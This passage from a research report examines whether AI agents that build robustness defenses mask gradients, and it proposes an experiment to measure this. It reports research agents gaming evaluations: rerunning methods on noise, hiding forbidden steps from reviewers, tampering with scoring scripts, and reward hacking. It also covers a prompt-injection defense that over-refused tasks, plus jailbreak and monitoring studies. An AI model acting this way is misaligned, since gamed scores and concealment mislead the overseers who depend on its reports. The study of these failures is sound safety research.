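With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the defense stopped most attacks, but the agent rarely finished the user's task. (The 7.2% in the middle column is an average of the judge's scores, so it can include partly finished tasks.) Presumably the defense had taught the agent to refuse whole requests that involved its stored notes, when it only needed to ignore the planted rule. This problem did not show up on the 25 attack-free tasks, which came from a separate benchmark and of which the agent still completed 94.9%.

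The loop did little to discourage a defense that refuses too much. In its formal description, HARD learns from both successful attacks and tasks the agent failed to finish. According to the appendix, however, the failures it collected were exactly the successful attacks. Excessive refusals are not successful attacks, so the loop did not collect them as failures to learn from. The same thing happened in the benchmark-repair experiment, where a verifier ended up rejecting every honest solution because nobody was testing it on real ones.

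### Agents that trained models against ten failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a much larger search that is closer to the defense-building loop this report is about. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including complying with jailbreaks, following injected instructions, flattering users and lying under pressure. Each failure had its own team of five agents.

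An agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing how it performed. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. A run lasted up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure.

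For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

> closed = ( score after training − score before ) / ( 1 − score before )

Each benchmark result was the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that training closed. A model that resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% after it closed half the gap, which gives 0.5. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. For values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.34 but the geometric mean is 0.17, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore can't get a high score by doing very well on one benchmark and badly on the others.

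The search improved the score it was optimizing on all ten failures, and much of the gain carried over to tests the agents hadn't optimized. For every failure, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then applied the leading method with the best held-out result to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gain persisted. They also ran Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke another into misbehaving. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

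The variety of benchmarks seems to have been necessary, because when the researchers let agents optimize a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize. A loop that scores image defenses with one attack resembles the single-benchmark experiment. A loop that uses AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, is only somewhat closer to the version that worked, especially since three of the four rely on gradients.

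The agents' 150 methods varied little. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both were the dominant approaches in the literature. If agents behave similarly with image classifiers, most of their candidate defenses will be variations on adversarial training, the group of defenses whose claims held up best between 2018 and 2020. This preference for established approaches would then lower the masking rate.

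The researchers could push agents away from those habits by accepting only methods that another model rated as novel. The novel methods scored as well as or better than the usual ones on the benchmarks. Under Petri, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for flattery did worse. Benchmark scores may therefore stop predicting independent test results when agents are rewarded for new ideas.

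### What the training cost

To stop agents from damaging a model's general abilities, the evaluator tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. It rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this required a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Instruction following got worse in all ten reported models. For five failures, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points, just within the limit set by the rule. This could happen even if the agents weren't aiming for it. When a search can make a model safer by making it slightly worse at following instructions, it will tend to move toward the limit, because losses within the limit aren't penalized. For the same reason, a search for image defenses that requires a minimum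 clean accuracy will probably select defenses close to that minimum.

### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The study team implemented the ideas, trained the models three times with different random seeds and scored them the same way. For all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

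This doesn't show that agents are better researchers than humans, and the study doesn't present it as a direct comparison. The humans submitted one version without seeing any results, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, so any score above zero was enough to beat those ideas.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably inflated it. The held-out benchmark and Petri partly correct for this, because luck on one test is unlikely to repeat on the others.

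On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Giving agent teams a human idea to start from made no measurable difference, based on 30 runs with one and 30 without. At least for problems with good benchmarks, agents and people seem to explore similar ideas, which makes the human record a more reasonable guide to agents' defenses than it would be if they explored very different ones.

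### Did anyone attack the trained models adaptively?

For jailbreaks, the agents optimized against two collections of attacks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench prompts were stored outputs of two earlier attacks, PAIR and GCG. PAIR has a language model reword requests until they work, and GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that gets a model to comply. The held-out benchmark, StrongREJECT, used a different family of jailbreaks. All of these attacks were fixed, meaning that nobody adapted them to the trained model.

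Petri comes closer to an adaptive attack, because its auditor invents a new disguise for a harmful request and, in longer conversations, can react to the model's replies. But the auditor's instructions describe the failure in general terms and don't include how the model was trained. Neither the main text nor the appendices on benchmarks and the research loop describe an attack designed for a particular trained model. An adaptive attacker would, for example, have run GCG on the trained model or studied what the winning method changed. Many of the agents' defenses against jailbreaks edited the direction in the network's internal activity associated with refusing, which gives an attacker an obvious place to start.

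The study shows that agent-built defenses can generalize to new fixed attacks and to a somewhat flexible auditor. But the twelve defenses tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also often looked good against fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks then broke all of them.

### How often research agents cheat

After each run, a monitor read everything the agents had done, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%).

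In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in 8 they tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only cases the monitor caught, and the monitor searched for agents that weren't trying very hard to hide.

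In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) report a rate twenty times higher for a different act, attempted tampering with the evaluation. Their agents had to improve a model for credit risk, image classification or the sentiment of film reviews, and could edit the script that computed the score. In about half of the episodes, the agent proposed a change to that script or to the way it reported results. The researchers counted any such change as attempted tampering, whatever the reason for it. They also recorded attempts to read the test data during training, and found none.

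Their figure is weak evidence about current research agents. It comes from TinyLlama and Qwen1.5, which have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and are several generations old. The rate was 0.5 for both models, and each model ran for the same number of episodes under each of two agent designs. The rate would be exactly 0.5 if one design always edited the script and the other never did, and it would then reflect the design more than any inclination to cheat.

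When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score with a clean copy of the scoring script that the agent couldn't reach, successful tampering fell to zero, and the median episode took 25% to 31% longer. Agents could still have leaked test data into training, and scripted attackers did so every time until the researchers blocked that too.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these counts. It found that 17 models gamed the evaluation, without being prompted to, in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

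### Why none of these is a masking rate

The attacks on HARD and on the trained models all consisted of text, and the GCG prompts among them were made with gradients computed on other models. No test used the gradients of the model it was attacking, so hiding them could not change a defense's score. A loop of this kind therefore wouldn't favor defenses that mask gradients, and it wouldn't detect them either. HARD's losses under the adaptive attack are evidence about how often agent-built defenses break, but those losses came from patterns and rules that were too narrow.

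The cheating counts miss gradient masking for a different reason, which is that an agent can mask gradients by mistake, without cheating. The monitor for the ten alignment failures checked whether a method had copied a stronger model, used benchmark data or relied on a larger model to produce its data, and whether the written description matched the code. A rounding layer masks gradients but would pass all of these checks if it were described accurately. It would also pass the checks of Atinafu and Cohen, because adding it doesn't change the scoring script. Locking the script wouldn't help, since an unmodified copy that runs PGD would report the same inflated accuracy.

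Most of the cheating among the 1,601 methods was rerunning, which is unrelated to gradients. The 2.4% is a share of all the methods that agents tried. None of the ten reported winners involved cheating, because cheating rarely raised the score much in that study. Gradient masking can raise a gradient-based score far more, so it could be much more common among winners than among candidates.

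## Estimating the rate for an agent, and the experiment that would test it

The experiments on existing agents don't give a masking rate, so an estimate has to start from the human rate and adjust it. The adjustment is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. Tripling the odds always gives a valid probability, whereas tripling a probability of 73% would give 219%.

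The 73% from the 2018 survey is 8/11, so its odds are 8 to 3, or about 2.7 to 1. Suppose an agent that optimizes against a known fixed suite is three times as prone to masking, in odds, as the authors of 2018 were:

> 2.67 × 3 = 8, and 8 ÷ (8 + 1) = 89%

Or suppose the only difference from those authors is a separate adaptive attacker that screens the candidates and cuts the odds to a fifth:

> 2.67 ÷ 5 = 0.53, and 0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 1) = 35%

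If both factors apply, the estimate is 62%. The factors are illustrative, not measured. The table shows the results of halving and doubling them, and of starting from the lower rates that the 2020 survey supports.

| Odds multiplied by | From 73% (2018) | From 60% (2020, clear and possible cases) | From 27% (2020, clear cases only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 90% | 69% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | 52% |
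| 1.5 | 80% | 69% | 35% |
| 2/5 | 52% | 38% | 13% |
| 1/5 | 35% | 23% | 7% |
| 1/10 | 21% | 13% | 4% |

With a starting rate of 73%, halving or doubling the factor of 3 only moves the estimate between 80% and 94%, because it is already close to 100%. Halving or doubling the screening factor moves it between 21% and 52%. The choice of survey matters at least as much as either factor.

A factor of 3 is plausible if the scoring attack is fairly good. In the earlier example, where 5% of candidates mask their gradients and masking adds 4 points on average, going from 50 candidates to 150 multiplies the odds of a masked winner by about 2.7. The factor falls to about 1.5 if masking adds only 2 points, and rises to over 100 if masked candidates always outscore unmasked ones.

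The screening factor depends on how many masked and unmasked defenses get past the attacker:

> odds after passing = odds before × (share of masked defenses that pass) ÷ (share of unmasked defenses that pass)

An attacker that stops 80% of masked winners and no others cuts the odds to a fifth, but 80% is a demanding standard. The best combination of agents that Carlini and colleagues tested broke 37% of real research code. An attacker that stopped 37% of masked winners and no others would lower the estimate only from 73% to 63%.

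### Comparing papers with winners

The human rate is per published paper. Athalye and colleagues counted each accepted paper once, however many variants its authors had tried and dropped. An agent's result is the best of a recorded number of candidates, such as the 100 experiments in a *Claudini* run. Comparing published papers with all of an agent's candidates would make the agent look too good, because most candidates never score well enough to be published. Comparing them with only the best of 150 candidates would not show whether agents mask gradients more often or just search longer.

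A fair comparison between human teams and agents uses only the defense each finally chose and records how many candidates each tried. Each agent run could save its best-scoring defense after 10, 25, 50 and 150 candidates. Checking those four defenses for masking would show how the masking rate changes as the search gets longer, and a human team that tried 25 variants could be compared with the defenses the agents saved after 25 candidates. Defenses from both groups should also have to meet the same minimum score, since papers with poor scores rarely get published.

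Luck inflates a winner's score even without masking, as it probably did for the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. An experiment on image defenses could rescore each winner on new images before anyone attacks it. Otherwise, a drop of a few points caused by that inflation could be mistaken for a successful attack.

A paper proposes a training recipe, but an agent's search loop can return a single trained network that scored well by chance. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) trained networks with identical settings and different random seeds. In some runs, accuracy was much higher under the ten-step PGD used to pick the best version than under AutoAttack. Most of the gap came from the Square Attack, which beat PGD without using gradients, so those networks were masking their gradients. Retraining each winning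 recipe with several seeds would show whether the recipe always produces masking or the search picked a network that masked by chance.

### Three ways to score the candidates

The 89% estimate applies to the simplest setup, in which the agent can see a fixed suite of attacks and is scored against it. Nearly every cause of the human failures remains. The attacks may use a poor loss, take too few steps, target the wrong component or follow useless gradients, and each of these faults can raise the agent's score. The agent knows about BPDA and EOT, but using them doesn't raise its score. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility".

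Replacing the suite with AutoAttack removes many badly chosen losses and step sizes, and its Square Attack exposes some masking, as it did with TRADES. AutoAttack still misses masking that makes all four of its attacks fail, because it runs against the defense as built and doesn't identify which part to bypass.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defense that makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and takes predictions from several layers of the network. It then combines the predictions with a step called CrossMax, which prevents any single layer from dominating. The defense had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced changes that looked like the target class, which many people take as a sign of real robustness.

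Zhang and colleagues used standard techniques to lower the defense's accuracy under attack. PGD with 500 steps lowered it to 54.0%. Adversarial examples made against a version that used a simple average instead of CrossMax lowered it to 32.6% when run on the real defense. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures are approximate because they come from 100 test images, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

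A defense that scores 61.8% under AutoAttack would easily beat ordinary adversarial training in a search. People have built one such defense without meaning to, so an agent could too, but one example doesn't show how common they are. The estimate for this setup should fall between the estimates for a weaker visible suite and for a good adaptive attacker, though the human record doesn't show where.

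In the last setup, a hidden attacker studies each submission and designs an attack for it, and the agent sees only the score. This makes it much harder to tune a defense to known attacks, and the attacker can choose the right component to target and the right loss to optimize. But this setup still repeats the human researchers' mistake of treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness, because any defense the attacker can't break is accepted. After seeing 150 scores, an agent may also have learned which designs the attacker is bad at attacking.

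In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues used a weaker model to repair the programs that check agents' work in benchmarks, then had Claude Opus 5 attack the repaired programs with their code in view. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts when the weaker model had searched for new attacks after every repair, compared with 72.5% when a single repair had drawn on a fixed collection of attacks. Screening with a weaker attacker can therefore improve a defense but still leave it open to many attacks from a stronger one, so the final test needs different attackers.

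### The deciding experiment

The experiment would run several agents in each of the three setups, with the same task, threat model, starting code and computing budget. For example, three agent models could each do 15 separate runs per setup, which gives 45 defenses per setup and 135 in all. In each run, the agent would submit one defense with its code, weights and a written claim of robust accuracy. The organizers would freeze each submission before the final attackers see it.

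Independent attackers would then get the defenses in random order, without knowing which setup produced them or whether the builder was a person or an agent. Otherwise they might try harder on the defenses they expect to fail. The organizers should put all the descriptions into one format, since writing style and code comments could reveal that an agent built the defense. Attackers should spend the same number of hours on each defense.

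Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation contained a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the limit, and a developer of the defense found it. In the corrected version of their PGD attack, one script saved the adversarial images to disk and a separate script tested them on the original defense. The experiment should require every claimed break to be tested this way. It should also include some defenses with known masking, disguised as ordinary submissions. If attackers identify masking in 80% of those and never report masking where there is none, a measured rate of 40% implies a true rate of about 50%.

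The attackers would record separately whether each defense breaks and whether it masks its gradients. A useful first step is to check whether the original scoring attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this. For each image, the test keeps all of the network except the last layer and trains a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies of the image from copies altered by the full permitted amount. This guarantees that the modified network has adversarial examples within the limit, so an attack that can't find one is too weak.

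The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test, which requires success on at least 95% of images. One succeeded on only 4%. Its evaluation code had let some of the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed that and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

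The test identifies a weak attack but doesn't show whether masking made it weak. It can also miss mistakes in how an evaluator uses a sound attack, which is why EMPIR, the defense with high- and low-precision networks, passed. EMPIR's original attack pushed each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a wrong answer. The 2020 case study left open whether masking inflated EMPIR's score, and this mistake makes that explanation less likely.

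To diagnose masking, an attacker should change only the gradients and keep the loss, the number of steps and the limit the same. In *Keep It Real*, for example, PGD with the true gradients left the Hyperprior defense at 78.84% accuracy, about the same as with no attack, while PGD with gradients from a substitute network reduced it to 0.98%. If only a new loss or more steps lowers the accuracy, the defense is broken but not masked. A defense can also be masked without being broken, which is the case when repaired gradients lower accuracy more than the raw ones do but leave it near the builder's claim.

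The organizers should fix the thresholds for these decisions in advance. *Auto-ART*, for instance, screens for masking with a threshold of 0.15 on the difference between white-box and black-box results. The agents shouldn't see the thresholds, because their search could then settle on defenses that score just below them.

### How many defenses it takes

Suppose the true masking rate is 78% in one group, the raw share from the 2018 survey, and 50% in another. For a standard comparison at the 5% significance level that would detect this difference four times out of five (80% power), the number needed in each group is

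> n = [ 1.96 · √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84 · √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ = 0.78, p₂ = 0.50, and p̄ is their average, 0.64. The result is (1.33 + 0.55)² ÷ 0.0784, or about 45 defenses per group. The number needed falls to about 12 for telling 89% from 35%, and rises to more than 90 for telling 89% from 73%. An experiment with 45 per group could show whether a good hidden attacker helps, but would probably not detect a threefold difference in odds between agents and people.

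The nine papers from 2018 are too few to serve as the human group, however many agents take part. Even if a huge experiment established that agents mask exactly 50% of the time, seven masked defenses out of nine would still be compatible with the same rate for humans. At a 50% rate, at least seven of nine defenses would be masked 9% of the time, and a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur 18% of the time.

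The figure of 45 also assumes independent defenses. In *Claudini*, two separate runs of the same model against the same target produced very different algorithms, but two different models, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, arrived at the same idea in another experiment. If groups of m defenses have a correlation of ρ within each group, the number needed grows by a factor of

> 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 15 runs per model and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, so 45 defenses carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Using the same models in every setup reduces this problem when comparing setups, but conclusions about agents in general would require more models. Runs should also not share results, or the defenses will be even more alike.

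### Testing more than recall

Current agents were probably trained on papers describing the 2018 attacks and on many later papers about them. If the task is to defend CIFAR-10 classifiers, an agent can avoid thermometer encoding because it recalls that this defense was broken, or it can copy a robust recipe from a leaderboard. A low masking rate would then be evidence of recall rather than of an ability to recognize masking in a new design.

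Carlini and colleagues considered the same problem for agents that attack defenses. They didn't think it was a major concern, because the agents' success rates were low and giving them the earlier attack papers barely helped. That reasoning is weaker for more capable agents, and for agents that build defenses, which only need to remember which ideas to avoid. Carlini and colleagues suggested adding newer defenses as they appear, and that remedy suits this experiment too.

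The experiment has to attack the newer type of defense using gradients, or there will be no gradient masking to measure. This rules out some current work on web agents, which read and operate web pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tailors its attacks to each defense, but the attacker uses up to ten rounds of responses to change visible instructions on the page and makes no pixel-level changes.

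Defenses that clean the images a web agent sees are a better candidate. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several on web-shop pages. Against an attacker who didn't know the defense, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack using BPDA and two noise draws per step lowered these to 8.3% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues saw attacks keep improving up to about 100 draws, so the 12.1% for noise may still be too high.

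The setting is new, but cleaning an image before classifying it is close to what PixelDefend did in 2018, and an agent may see the connection. There may be no type of defense that is completely unfamiliar. The human group should therefore be people working now who have read the same papers as the agent and have the same task and access to scores.

The human teams should be able to revise their work, unlike the human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They would have to log every variant they score and any help they get from AI systems. Collecting published defenses instead would be cheaper, but most of the published code that Carlini and colleagues tried wouldn't run.

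Human labor would be the experiment's main expense. The alignment study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors. At those rates, 45 human submissions of 40 hours each would cost $270,000, and 135 agent runs of 48 hours each would cost about $26,000.
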